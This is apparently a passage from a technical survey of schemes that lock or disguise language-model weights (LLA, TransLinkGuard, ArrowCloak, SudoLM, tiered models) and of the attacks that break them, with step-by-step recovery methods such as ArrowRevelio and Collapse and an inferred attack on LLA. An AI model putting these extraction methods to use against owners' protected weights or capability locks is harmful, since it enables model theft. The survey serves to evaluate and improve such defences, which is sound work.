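Suppose there are four protected neurons with outputs (10, 2, 4, 0), and an output feature gives them the weights (5, 1, 0, 2). The feature's value is $50 + 2 + 0 + 0 = 52$, almost all of it from the first neuron. Take the rotation

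$$H = \frac12\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & 1 & -1\\ 1 & 1 & 1 & 1\\ 1 & -1 & -1 & 1\\ 1 & 1 & -1 & -1\end{pmatrix}.$$

It turns the outputs into (8, −6, 4, −2) and the weights into (4, −1, 2, −3). The feature's value is still $32 + 6 + 8 + 6 = 52$, but every position now contributes to it. Suppose the key moves the values in positions 1, 2, 3 and 4 to positions 3, 1, 4 and 2. The owner reorders the weights with this key and publishes (−1, −3, 4, 2). A licensed device reorders the outputs to (−6, −2, 8, 4) and gets 52. A thief who doesn't reorder the outputs multiplies (8, −6, 4, −2) by the published weights and gets 22.

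A small circuit attached to the output of the accelerator's multipliers performs the shuffle. It is a Beneš network, made of switches that each pass two signals straight through or swap them, depending on a key bit. Sixteen signals need 56 switches, or 3.5 key bits per neuron, so 7,168 key bits protect 2,048 neurons. The 56 switches have $2^{56}$ settings but produce only about $2^{44}$ different orders, so many strings of key bits work equally well.

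Like HPNN's chip, this accelerator has to hide the lock's outputs, because an attacker can calculate the inputs and compare the two.

### How LLA performed

Li and colleagues tested LLA on four public Minitron models with 4 or 8 billion parameters, protecting between 256 and 8,192 neurons. They tried ten random keys per setting, and LLA made the models unusable in every setting.

They also removed parts of the design from one 8-billion-parameter model and tried 100 random keys. Wrong keys did little harm if the owner chose the block or the neurons without regard to outliers. Without the rotation, some wrong keys worked fairly well because they happened to leave the most important neurons in place. When the owner used outliers to choose the block and neurons and also applied the rotation, even sign flips damaged the model under every wrong key.

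An attacker could learn the sign-flip key. On Llama-3.1 Minitron 4B, the training step from the 2024 attack on HPNN recovered all the key bits under various settings. To estimate the permutation key, which determines the position of each neuron, Li and colleagues trained a table of numbers for each group and then chose the largest entries.

This attack worked better than a genetic algorithm. With 256 protected neurons, it restored at most 86% of the neurons to their original places, and with 8,192, at most 38%. Guessing would restore about 6%. The attack was less effective without an oracle.

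Each attack was limited to two hours on one graphics card, which is very little computation compared with training such a model. A larger key gives the attacker more to learn in the same time, so part of the drop from 86% to 38% may come from the time limit. The short key looks particularly weak. At 86%, about 36 neurons are still out of place across 16 groups. Each group has only 120 possible swaps, so an attacker could try all 1,920 and keep those that bring the outputs closer to the oracle's. Li and colleagues used swaps in their genetic algorithm, but do not report starting it from the best trained result.

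A longer key requires more computation. The overhead of less than 0.1% is for 2,048 protected neurons. If the accelerator multiplies by $H$ like any other matrix, the overhead grows with the square of the number of protected neurons, so protecting 8,192 would take 16 times as much computation. That would still be less than 2% of the total for a 4-billion-parameter model.

No one has proved that finding the permutation is hard. Li and colleagues argue that the 2024 attack's test of single neurons cannot work here, because the locked layer is wider than its input and the rotation ties the key bits together. Their argument does not rule out other methods.

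Li and colleagues concede that an attacker could distill a replacement for the locked block, and this attack also looks practical. In Minitron 4B, the feed-forward part of one block has about 57 million weights, or 1.4% of the model, so replacing it should take much less training than copying the whole model.

### Disguised weights on an ordinary GPU

LLA needs an accelerator with a shuffling circuit. Other schemes need only a TEE, which many devices already have, and an ordinary graphics processor (GPU). The TEE holds the key, and the GPU does most of the arithmetic with disguised weights. The device's owner can see everything on the GPU but nothing inside the TEE.

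*Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) measured the speedup that leads designers to accept this exposure. GPT2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, took 23.3 seconds per input when it ran entirely in an Intel TEE, and 4.3 seconds when the large multiplications ran on a GPU with undisguised weights.

To compute $XW$ for a private weight matrix $W$, the TEE gives the GPU a disguised matrix $\tilde W$, receives $X\tilde W$ and converts this to $XW$. The conversion must take far fewer steps than the multiplication, or the TEE might as well do the multiplication itself. For $l$ tokens and a square matrix with $n$ columns, the multiplication takes about $n^2 l$ steps, and the conversion can take only about $nl$. This limits designers to simple disguises, such as reordering the columns, multiplying each column by a secret number or adding a mask with a simple structure.

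TransLinkGuard (2024) reorders the rows and columns of a model's weight matrices. Some of these shuffles cancel out as data moves through a block, but in the feed-forward part, the TEE has to put the values into a secret order before the GPU can multiply them by the last weight matrix. Someone who copies the weights but doesn't have the TEE gets useless answers.

### ArrowMatch

These disguises share a weakness when the owner fine-tunes a public model on private data. Fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly, so each column of the private matrix points in almost the same direction as the corresponding public column. Reordering the columns or multiplying them by positive numbers does not change their directions.

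Suppose a public column is (3, 4), fine-tuning changes it to (3.1, 3.9), and the disguise doubles it to (6.2, 7.8). The cosine of the angle between two columns is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The disguised column's cosine with (3, 4) is 0.9996, but its cosine with another public column, (4, −3), is only 0.03, so an attacker can easily tell which public column it came from.

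Real columns have hundreds or thousands of entries, and unrelated ones are almost always nearly perpendicular to each other. Wang and colleagues measured the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between columns. The distance between a fine-tuned column and its public original averaged 0.0006. The next closest public column was at a distance of 0.80.

The ArrowMatch attack recovers the permutation by matching each disguised column to the closest public column. It then rescales each disguised column to the length of its match and fine-tunes the resulting model on data labelled by querying the protected model, using less than 1% of the original amount of training data.

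Wang and colleagues tested five schemes on 12 combinations of model and task. The matching recovered at least 99.98% of the permutation on the models for which they report recovery. On average, the stolen copies were 1.67 times as accurate as those made by a black-box attacker, who has the same small amount of data but sees none of the private weights. Copies made with full access to the weights were 1.70 times as accurate as the black-box copies. A copy of BERT, a small language model, stolen from TransLinkGuard scored 91.74% on judging whether film reviews are positive, compared with 91.86% for a copy made with full access.

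The ratios probably exaggerate what a thief gains, because the baseline is weak. On the film reviews, the black-box attacker scored 55.28%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. BERT should normally score much higher when trained on several hundred labelled sentences. The attack's success in recovering the permutation does not depend on this baseline and is the stronger evidence against the schemes.

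### ArrowCloak

In the same paper, Wang and colleagues proposed a disguise that changes the direction of every column. ArrowCloak adds a multiple of one secret vector $v$ to each:

$$\tilde w_i = p_i w_i + q_i v.$$

Here $w_i$ is a private column, and $p_i$ and $q_i$ are secret numbers that differ for each column. The TEE then shuffles the columns. To undo the mask, the TEE needs the product $Xv$, which takes only about $nl$ steps to compute. It then subtracts the right multiple of $Xv$ from each column of the GPU's result. With ArrowCloak, GPT2-XL took 6.4 seconds per input.

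ArrowMatch's accuracy against this disguise was only 1.10 times that of the black-box baseline. Wang and colleagues also argued that recovering the weights amounts to solving a Learning with Errors (LWE) problem, which means solving a system of equations that contains small random errors, with all arithmetic done modulo a fixed number. Cryptographers believe LWE is hard and base encryption systems on it.

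### Reused noise

In February 2026, Saini, Jiang and Liu attacked TransLinkGuard-style permutation keys without using a public model. Their attack, described in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, targets the noise that the TEE uses to hide its shuffle.

In the feed-forward part, the GPU computes the values before the TEE shuffles them. If the TEE returned the same values in a new order, the attacker could compare the two lists and recover the permutation. The TEE therefore adds random noise $m$ before returning them. When the GPU returns the product, the TEE has to subtract the noise's effect, $mW$. Computing $mW$ for fresh noise takes as much work as the multiplication that the TEE offloaded to the GPU.

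To save time, the TEE can prepare a few noise vectors and their effects in advance and combine them in random proportions for each query. The noise then differs each time, but it always lies in the small space spanned by the stored vectors. With a single stored vector, for instance, an attacker could run the same input twice and subtract one shuffled list from the other, which would cancel the values and leave a multiple of the shuffled noise vector. After enough queries, the attacker can identify the noise space, remove its influence and match the values to their shuffled positions.

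Saini and colleagues recovered the secrets of one layer of LLaMA-3 8B in about six minutes and report that their attack scales to models with 405 billion parameters. The attack requires no flaw in the TEE. Fresh noise would stop the attack, but computing the effect of that noise would remove most of the benefit of using a GPU.

### ArrowRevelio

ArrowCloak's mask also reuses a secret. Every column has a different amount of mask, but all the masks point in the direction of $v$. In August 2026, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, used this to break the scheme with an attack called ArrowRevelio. The attacker needs only the disguised weights and the public model:

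1. Subtract the average column from every disguised column, then use singular value decomposition, a standard matrix calculation, to find the direction in which the columns vary most. This is almost exactly the direction of $v$.
2. Remove the part of every public and disguised column that lies in this direction.
3. Match what remains by cosine, using each public column once.
4. For each matched pair, estimate how much mask the disguised column contains and how much the disguise scaled it, then reverse both.

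For example, suppose $v$ is (0, 0, 10) and the private column (3, 4, 1) becomes (3, 4, 51). Once the attacker finds that all the masks lie along the third coordinate, they can ignore that coordinate and match the column by its first two entries, 3 and 4. They then use the third entry of the public column to estimate the mask. A stronger mask hides each column better but makes the shared direction easier to find. In the layers that Liu and colleagues measured, the estimated direction was never more than 0.032 degrees off.

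The attack recovered between 99.92% and 100% of the permutation in tests on six combinations of model and task, including image generation. The rebuilt BERT model gave the same answer as the original on 99.54% of the film reviews. The attack on BERT took 11.5 seconds and needed no queries or labelled data.

Liu and colleagues also found that the LWE argument runs in the wrong direction. To show that ArrowCloak is hard to break, Wang and colleagues needed to show that anyone who could break it could also solve LWE. They instead rewrote ArrowCloak's equation to look like LWE, which does not prove that breaking it is hard, since easy problems can also be written in the form of hard ones. The rewritten equation was also not a valid LWE problem. Its rounding of the matrices breaks the equality, and its coefficients and errors both depend on the private weights, whereas LWE requires them to be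 independent.

An obvious fix is to use several mask directions. Liu and colleagues tried this on BERT, whose columns have 768 entries in most layers. The last column of the table compares the TEE's extra arithmetic with the computation needed to do all the protected multiplications inside the TEE.

| Mask directions | Permutation recovered | Agreement with the original | TEE's extra arithmetic |
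|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 99.54% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 100% | 95.53% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 100% | 90.02% | 25% |
| 256 | 100% | 74.43% | 50% |
| 512 | 99.98% | 48.05% | 100% |

With 512 directions, the copy agrees with the original no more often than a coin flip would, although the attacker still knows nearly the whole permutation. The masks cover two thirds of the space, where the attacker cannot separate them from the private weights. But the TEE then does as much arithmetic as it would without a GPU.

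### Collapse

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, published a more general attack in September. They noticed that the main schemes are built from four operations, and that any affordable combination of them can be written as

$$\tilde W = (W + S + L)\,D\,\Pi.$$

$S$ is a sparse mask, which changes only a small fraction of the weights. $L$ is a low-rank mask like ArrowCloak's, whose columns all lie in a space with few dimensions. $D$ scales the columns and $\Pi$ reorders them. Repeating the operations does not help the designer because, for instance, two reorderings in a row are equivalent to a single one.

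None of the four operations hides the columns' directions completely. Scaling and reordering preserve them, a sparse mask barely tilts them, and a low-rank mask leaves most dimensions untouched. The Collapse attack recovers the directions by comparing disguised copies of the same matrix, which an attacker gets whenever the TEE changes its keys.

To align two copies, the attacker takes $k$ columns from each and counts the independent directions spanned by all $2k$ columns. If each copy's mask spans $r$ dimensions and both selections come from the same $k$ original columns, the count is $k + 2r$. Each column in the second selection that has no match in the first adds one. With $k = 32$ and $r = 2$, a perfect match gives 36, and one unmatched column gives 37. The attacker swaps columns and recounts to work out which column in one copy corresponds to which in the other.

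With four aligned copies, the attacker can separate the weights from the low-rank masks, since only the masks change from copy to copy. The attacker then uses the public model to recover the original column order and approximate column lengths. Weights that differ unusually from the public ones are probably covered by the sparse mask, so the attacker replaces them with the public values. Finally, the attacker fine-tunes the model on at most 1% of the original amount of training data.

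Zhou and colleagues tested Collapse on ten combinations of model and task, using models with 86 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They attacked TransLinkGuard, ArrowCloak, NNSplitter (which uses a sparse mask), TSQP (which scales the weights) and LoRO (which uses a low-rank mask). The table gives average accuracies, with the middle column showing the results when the attacker fine-tunes the disguised weights directly.

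| Disguise | Without Collapse | With Collapse |
|---|---|---|
| NNSplitter | 39.61% | 90.54% |
| LoRO | 41.07% | 90.63% |
| TSQP | 40.46% | 90.53% |
| TransLinkGuard | 41.04% | 90.59% |
| ArrowCloak | 40.97% | 90.33% |
| All four operations | 39.69% | 89.97% |

An attacker with full access to the weights averaged 91.11%, and one who could only fine-tune the public model averaged 62.51%. Collapse reached about 1.45 times this black-box baseline, and full access reached 1.46 times. As in the ArrowMatch tests, some of the baseline scores are close to guessing, but that does not affect how close the copies came to full access.

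The result for LoRO contradicts its designers' evaluation. *LoRO* (Xiong, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used a public model to attack earlier schemes, proposed a dense mask as the remedy, and reported that theft from LoRO reached only 0.94 times its baseline. ArrowCloak's designers also tested their scheme against their own attack and reported near-complete protection.

Several schemes recommend changing the keys often, which can help the attacker because each change provides another copy to compare. Keeping the same key would not protect ArrowCloak either, because ArrowRevelio needs only one copy.

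### A repair without an adapted attack

Zhou and colleagues propose adding an operation that mixes columns. The TEE might replace columns $a$ and $b$ with $a + b$ and $2a + 3b$. To recover $a$, it takes three times the first mixture and subtracts the second. The full design mixes rows in a similar way:

$$\tilde W = M_X^{-1}(W + L + S)\,M_W.$$

$M_W$ mixes the columns, $M_X^{-1}$ mixes the rows, and the TEE multiplies the input by $M_X$ to compensate. Both matrices are mostly zeros, so the extra work is small. One BERT block took 903 milliseconds, compared with 923 for ArrowCloak. Against this disguise, Collapse produced copies that averaged 62.23% accuracy, the same as the black-box baseline in those tests.

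Zhou and colleagues caution that they used Collapse without adapting it to the new disguise, so they make no general claim of security. Mixing columns without also mixing rows would probably not be enough. If $a$ and $b$ are at right angles and equally long, $a + b$ has a cosine of about 0.7 with each, so an attacker could still pick out the two public columns. Mixing the rows changes every entry of a column and makes this comparison much harder, but nobody has shown that an attacker could not undo both steps together.

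Mixing larger groups of columns, as GroupCover (2024) does, takes more computation, and Wang and colleagues calculate that GroupCover leaves the TEE with too much work. In *SLIM* (2026), Wang, Guan and colleagues likewise describe existing schemes as either secure but slow or fast but insecure, and propose another design.

### Would matching reveal LLA's key?

Li and colleagues do not consider an attacker who has the public model the owner started from. The following argument, which is inferred from the published formulas and is not itself a published result, suggests that such an attacker could read LLA's key without an oracle.

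The locked file contains $\tilde W^{\text{up}}$, the private matrix with its neurons in a new order. Matching its columns to the public model reveals $P$. Since the rotation $R$ is also public, the attacker can apply $P^\top$ and $R^\top$ to the public model's $W^{\text{down}}$. This gives nearly the same rows as the locked matrix, in the order they had before the key shuffled them. Each locked row has only 16 possible matches, because the key moves rows only within their groups.

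In the four-neuron example, the owner's weights were (5, 1, 0, 2). Suppose the public model had (5, 1.2, 0, 2). The rotation turns these weights into (4.1, −0.9, 2.1, −2.9), and the locked file contains (−1, −3, 4, 2). Matching each rotated value to the closest value in the locked file gives the key, which moves positions 1, 2, 3 and 4 to positions 3, 1, 4 and 2. Real rows have thousands of entries instead of one, so the match should be much clearer.

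The rotation spreads each neuron's effect over many positions, which makes the key harder to learn by training. It does not help against matching, because the attacker can apply the same rotation to the public weights, and a rotation does not increase the overall difference between two matrices.

Sign-flipping keys would be even easier to recover. If the owner locked a fine-tuned model by reversing the signs of some neurons' weights, those neurons' weight vectors would point almost exactly opposite to their public originals.

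Li and colleagues locked public models as stand-ins for private ones, so their experiments don't show whether a locked, fine-tuned model can be matched to the public model it came from. Testing this would require fine-tuning one of these public models, locking it and trying to match it to the original. Extensive retraining might change the weights too much for a match.

If the owner trained the model from scratch, the attacker would have nothing to match. When Liu and colleagues tried to unlock a GPT-2 model using an independently trained model with the same architecture, they recovered only 0.09% of the permutation. Wang and colleagues suggest that even simple disguises may be enough for models trained from scratch, but they expect most owners to fine-tune public models because training a new one costs too much.

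## Keys that unlock part of a language model, 2021 to 2026

The locks described so far are meant to make a whole model useless without the key. A company may instead want to let everyone use its language model but reserve some abilities, such as detailed medical advice, for approved customers. Several designs do this with a secret that the user adds to the input. Early versions protected image classifiers.

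### Keys hidden in pictures

Ren, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Automatically Lock Your Neural Networks When You're Away*, trained classifiers to work only on pictures that contain a small secret pattern. Their method, M-LOCK, adds the pattern to about half of the training pictures and keeps their correct labels, then gives the other half wrong labels. M-LOCK teaches both behaviours to a single network because, if the owner trained a good network, a bad one and a third to choose between them, a thief could keep only the good one. Ren and colleagues suggest that a scratch on a camera lens could serve as the pattern, which would tie the model to one device.

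They tried three rules for choosing the wrong labels. The table shows the accuracy on CIFAR-10, where an unlocked network scored 89.76%.

| Wrong label | With the pattern | Without the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| The same class every time | 89.47% | 10.20% |
| The next class in the list | 89.92% | 1.48% |
| A random class | 90.41% | 8.06% |

The second rule gives the lowest accuracy without the pattern but is probably the easiest to undo. Random guessing would score 10%, so a network that scores 1.48% must still recognise the pictures. If it labels every bird a cat and every cat a deer, a thief can shift each answer back by one class. The third rule failed on German traffic signs, where the network got 49% right without the pattern. Ren and colleagues did not test an attacker who retrains the weights.

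*AUTHNET* (Cai, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a key that changes the entire input image. The device multiplies each pixel by a secret mask and adds a secret offset. To make the key, the owner picks a few rarely active neurons in a middle layer and calculates a mask and offset that activate them strongly. The owner then retrains the later layers to answer correctly when those neurons are active and randomly when they are not. Across six networks, accuracy without the key averaged about 22%, and legitimate users lost about one percentage point of accuracy.

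Cai and colleagues also tested an attacker who leaves the weights alone and trains a new mask and offset on labelled pictures. With 10% of the training data, a forged key raised one network's accuracy to 70.93%, compared with 86.95% for the real key. With 2%, a forged key raised another network's accuracy to 66.54%, compared with 74.54%. Cai and colleagues regard the remaining gap as evidence of security, but many thieves would accept the lower accuracy. In their fine-tuning tests, they retrained the networks on other sets of pictures and then measured accuracy on the original task. A thief would retrain on pictures from the original task, so these tests are weak evidence about theft.

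### A password in the prompt

A language model's key can be a string of text. In *SudoLM*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) used a key of ten random tokens. The user puts it in the system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation. Llama 2, one of the models they tested, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so ten of them allow about $10^{45}$ possible keys.

They trained the lock with direct preference optimisation, a standard way to teach a model which of two answers to give. Let $r(y)$ be the probability that the model gives an answer $y$, divided by the same probability before this training. If $a$ is the preferred answer to a prompt and $b$ is the rejected one, training minimises

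$$-\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln \frac{r(a)}{r(b)}\right).$$

Here $\beta$ sets the strength of the effect, and $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The quantity falls when the preferred answer becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely. SudoLM uses this training to tie detailed medical answers to the secret tokens that make up its key. In its training data, a detailed answer is preferred to a refusal when the question comes with the key, and the refusal is preferred when it doesn't.

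On the medical task, the locked version of Llama3-8B-Instruct correctly answered or refused 99.80% of test prompts, and its score on the general test MMLU fell only from 65.2% to 63.9%. In a second task, where the lock protected facts about invented authors, the same model correctly chose whether to answer or refuse 94.75% of the time. A model that never refused would have scored 90.91%, because few of the test questions were about protected authors.

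Liu and colleagues tested security with ten random keys of each of three lengths, and all 30 failed. With $10^{45}$ possible keys, 30 random guesses would fail against almost any lock. An attacker who has the weights does not need to guess, because the ability is still in the network and the password only affects whether the network uses it. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) found in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* that ordinary training can bring out an ability hidden behind a password, even if the trainer does not know the password.

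In the medical example, an attacker could even skip the training and use the original public model. GPT-4 scored Llama3-8B-Instruct's answers to the medical questions at 81.2 before Liu and colleagues locked the model, and the locked version's answers at 92.5 with the key.

A password is more useful when the company keeps the weights on its own servers. *Locket* (He, Duddu and Asokan, 2025) presents a lock designed for chatbot companies that sell several subscription levels. Locket trains adapters, small sets of extra weights that make the model refuse requests for features the customer has not paid for.

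### Scrambling the last step

Khan (2025), in *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)*, combined a text key with a second barrier near the end of the model. A language model's last block produces a list of numbers, the hidden state, and the output layer turns this list into a score for every possible next token. K-OTG inserts a step between the two that can multiply the hidden state by a matrix

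$$T = P\,S\,H_1 H_2 H_3.$$

$P$ reorders the numbers, $S$ reverses some of their signs, and each $H_i$ reflects the list as if in a mirror. For example, suppose the hidden state is (3, 1), and the output layer uses the first number as the score for "yes" and the second as the score for "no". The model then answers "yes". If $T$ swaps the numbers and then reverses the sign of the new first number, the list becomes (−1, 3) and the model answers "no".

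The matrix has an exact inverse, so a request with the right key gets normal output. The server derives a new $T$ from a secret for each request, which makes the scrambling hard to learn from many outputs. Khan also trained the model to output a fixed "blocked" marker when a request has no key. In normal use, the server returns this marker for such requests without running the model.

Khan tested two models, with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and gave them separate keys for general, coding and mathematical requests. Each key unlocked at least 91% of requests of its own type and at most 10% of requests of the other types. The tests used only about 20 examples per task, and the extra step slowed the models by about 40%.

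Khan states that the method works only if nobody can bypass the scrambling step. A company can ensure this on its own server. But someone who has the weights can run the model without that step, so the output layer receives the ordinary hidden state. The text key is then the only protection left, and it has the same weakness as SudoLM's.

### Two networks in one set of weights

A key can rearrange the weights instead of changing the input. Guo, Wu and Weinberger (2020), in *On Hiding Neural Networks Inside Neural Networks*, showed that one set of weights can hold several unrelated networks. They imagined an industrial spy smuggling a secret network out of a company inside a harmless one. Their 50-layer classifier did one task with its weights in the published order and another when a secret permutation rearranged them. When they trained it on four image datasets, each with its own weight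 order, its accuracy on each was within 0.7 percentage points of that of a network trained for that task alone.

In June 2026, El Feghali, Patel and colleagues applied this idea to language models in *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*. They wanted to let developers publish a model's weights without giving everyone its sensitive abilities. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy paper on open-weight models, describes key locks such as Deep-Lock as a promising but early-stage safeguard for this purpose.

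El Feghali and colleagues call their design a tiered language model. The weights in their published order form a public network, which works like any other language model. The key lists pairs of parts to swap, covering about 5% of the parameters. After the swaps, the same weights form a keyed network with additional abilities. Repeating the swaps restores the public network.

Each swap exchanges either two feed-forward neurons or two attention heads, the units of the attention part. A neuron moves with its incoming and outgoing weights, so swapping two neurons within one layer would change nothing, because the layer adds up its neurons' contributions and their order doesn't matter. The two neurons in a pair therefore have to come from different layers.

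Li and colleagues could add LLA's key to a finished model because they wanted the model to fail without it. A tiered model, however, has to work both before and after the key swaps its parameters. When El Feghali and colleagues swapped 5% of the parameters in Qwen-3-8B, which was trained without a key, its MMLU score fell from 74.7% to 50.8%, so they had to train their own models with the key from the beginning.

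### Training both networks

The first stage of training uses only public text. For each token, the error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next. Let $L_{\text{pub}}$ and $L_K$ be the average errors of the public and keyed networks. Let $S$ be the parameters that the key moves and $R$ all the others. Training adjusts each group to reduce a different error, using the gradients

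$$g_S = \nabla_S L_K, \qquad g_R = \tfrac12 \nabla_R L_{\text{pub}} + \tfrac12 \nabla_R L_K.$$

A gradient gives the direction in which an error rises fastest, and training moves the parameters the opposite way. Both networks influence the updates to $R$ equally, but only the keyed network influences the updates to $S$. The public network still uses the parameters in $S$, in their unswapped positions, but training can reduce its error only by changing $R$, so it learns to depend less on $S$.

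This prepares the model for the second stage, in which the owner freezes $R$ and trains $S$ on private data through the keyed network. Since the public network also contains $S$, these changes could disturb it. The owner therefore minimises

$$L_{\text{priv}} + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{old}} \,\|\, p_{\text{new}}).$$

$L_{\text{priv}}$ is the keyed network's error on the private data. The second term is a penalty for changing the public network's predictions on public text, where $p_{\text{old}}$ and $p_{\text{new}}$ are its probabilities for the next token $y$ before and after the changes:

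$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{old}} \,\|\, p_{\text{new}}) = \sum_y p_{\text{old}}(y)\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{old}}(y)}{p_{\text{new}}(y)}.$$

Suppose the public network originally gave two possible tokens a 50% chance each. The penalty is 0.005 if the probabilities move to 55% and 45%, and 0.51 if they move to 90% and 10%. It therefore discourages large changes to the public network much more than small ones. El Feghali and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1. A larger value protects the public network better but lets the keyed network learn less.

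### What the keyed networks learned

El Feghali and colleagues trained two models on English web text, one with 180 million parameters and one with 650 million, then gave the keyed networks three kinds of private material.

Training the larger model on 4 billion tokens of Spanish steadily reduced the keyed network's error on Spanish but did not improve the public network. Neither network got worse at English. A test with Portuguese gave similar results.

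They also trained the larger model to follow instructions. With another language model as judge, the keyed network's win rate rose from about 50% to over 85% within 500 training steps, while the public network's fell to about 15%. The final rates add up to roughly 100%, which suggests that the judge compared the networks with each other. If so, the public network's lower rate may only mean that the keyed network had improved.

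For the third test, they invented 400 people, each with an age, profession, hobby and salary, and trained the smaller model on their biographies. They gave each network three of a person's details and asked for the fourth. The keyed network recalled the facts about all 400 people perfectly, and the public network recalled none.

The 180-million-parameter design also worked with three keys in a hierarchy. El Feghali and colleagues trained the model on German, Turkish and Spanish in turn, and each higher level of access included the languages of the levels below it.

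### The cost of a tiered model

Training both networks at every step, as El Feghali and colleagues did for their main models, roughly doubles the computation needed for pretraining. In separate runs with 180 million parameters, they trained the keyed network only once every 20 steps. This added about 5% to the computation, and the keyed network performed nearly as well as one trained at every step. The public network also needed about 6% more steps than an ordinary model to reach the same error, and the 5% does not include those extra steps.

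El Feghali and colleagues estimate that the key for the larger model would take up only 12.71 KiB. A common alternative is to publish an ordinary model and send approved users an adapter that adds the private abilities. An adapter with similar performance would take up 11 MiB, about 859 times as much.

The adapter is convenient because its file is smaller, and it also has a security advantage. If the owner trains the private abilities only into the adapter, the published weights do not contain them, so no analysis of those weights could reveal them. A tiered model gives every attacker the private material and relies on the key to hide it. El Feghali and colleagues argue that adapters are harder to distribute and run at large scale, and that withholding them keeps researchers from studying the full model. These objections are reasonable for a company with many levels of access, but an owner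 with one secret and a few approved users would probably be safer with an adapter.

### Attacks on the key

El Feghali and colleagues tried three attacks on the 180-million-parameter model. In the first, the attacker has half of the biographies and trains the public network on them without the key. The network learned those 200 biographies within a few passes through the data, but it recalled nothing about the other 200 people even after 100 passes. A model that had never seen any of the biographies did equally well. The invented details follow no pattern, so an attacker cannot work out one person's salary from another's, and any correct answers about the other 200 people would have come from the hidden facts.

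In the second attack, the attacker knows part of the key. El Feghali and colleagues applied random subsets of the correct swaps, drawing 100 subsets of each size. Recall stayed near zero until they had applied more than 90% of the swaps, then rose steeply. This is much better for the defender than in the binarized networks that Basak and colleagues attacked, where each correct swap could raise accuracy a little and help the attacker find the next one. However, the test measured only recall of the biographies. A partly correct key might improve something else first, such as predictions on ordinary English text, which the keyed network also learned to make.

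The third attack uses the size of the weights to find the swapped parts. After private training, many of the keyed neurons have smaller weights than the others. El Feghali and colleagues ranked the neurons by weight size, assuming that the attacker knows how many the key moves. They report an F1 score of about 54%, compared with about 5% for random guessing. When the attacker chooses exactly as many neurons as the key moves, F1 equals the share of the choices that are correct.

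An attacker who found every keyed neuron would still have to work out the pairs. If the key makes $k$ swaps, its $2k$ neurons can form

$$\frac{(2k)!}{2^k\,k!}$$

different sets of pairs. Four neurons can pair up in only three ways, but the smaller model's key swaps 878 pairs of neurons, which gives more than $10^{2400}$ possibilities. Such numbers show only that an attacker cannot try every key, which was also true of the binarized networks.

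An attacker could also find the keyed parts more simply by comparing two versions of the model, although El Feghali and colleagues do not discuss this. The second stage of training changes only $S$, so an owner who published the model both before and after private training would reveal $S$ to anyone who compared the two files. The same would happen if an owner used one pretrained model and key for two products. The comparison would make the weight-size attack unnecessary, although it would not show which parts form pairs.

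Matching columns with a public model has no obvious use here, because the owner trains a tiered model from the beginning with its key.

El Feghali and colleagues say they did not test a structured search for the permutation, analysis of the network's internal activity, or attacks that combine clues from the weights with knowledge of the private task. They note that larger models might leak in ways theirs did not, and they offer no proof of security.

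In a related result, Guo and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any permutation of a network's weights would make it perform a given task well. So no fast method can solve every case unless P equals NP, but the cases that arise in practice could still be easy. The proof also allows any permutation of a layer's weights, whereas a tiered model swaps whole neurons and attention heads, and its training leaves traces in the weights.

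Nobody appears to have published an attack on tiered language models since June. Outsiders can try one, because the researchers released models with 20 million to 650 million parameters. The page for one of them, McGill-NLP's *TLM-70M*, also includes the key, so an attacker can check a guess against it.

### Hiding facts and hiding skills

Even a perfect key protects private material best when training on other text can't supply it. An attacker who wants the salary of an invented person has to get it from the keyed network or find the original data. The same applies to a company's customer records or unpublished measurements.

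A skill is different because an attacker can teach it to the public network using other examples, such as Spanish text that anyone can collect. El Feghali and colleagues spent about ten hours on eight graphics processors teaching their larger model Spanish, and about an hour and a half teaching it to follow instructions from a public dataset. An attacker with the same material could train the public network in similar computing time, without the key. The lock therefore protects the owner's work from being copied but doesn't prevent an attacker from reproducing the skill.

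The robustness tests covered only facts, so they do not show whether a public network would learn Spanish unusually quickly because the keyed network can already use it. To find out, someone could train the public network and an ordinary model on the same small amount of Spanish and compare how quickly each improves.

Much sensitive knowledge lies between these cases. El Feghali and colleagues give advanced virology research as an example of an ability that a developer might restrict. Someone could learn part of the field from published papers, but other parts might depend on data that only a few laboratories have. A key protects those other parts better than the published ones.

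To protect a skill, the owner would also have to make the public network hard to train. DLR-Lock, by Sakamoto and colleagues, makes fine-tuning harder for every purpose, including harmless ones. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) aims only to keep a released model from learning one chosen ability from new data, while leaving it useful for everything else.
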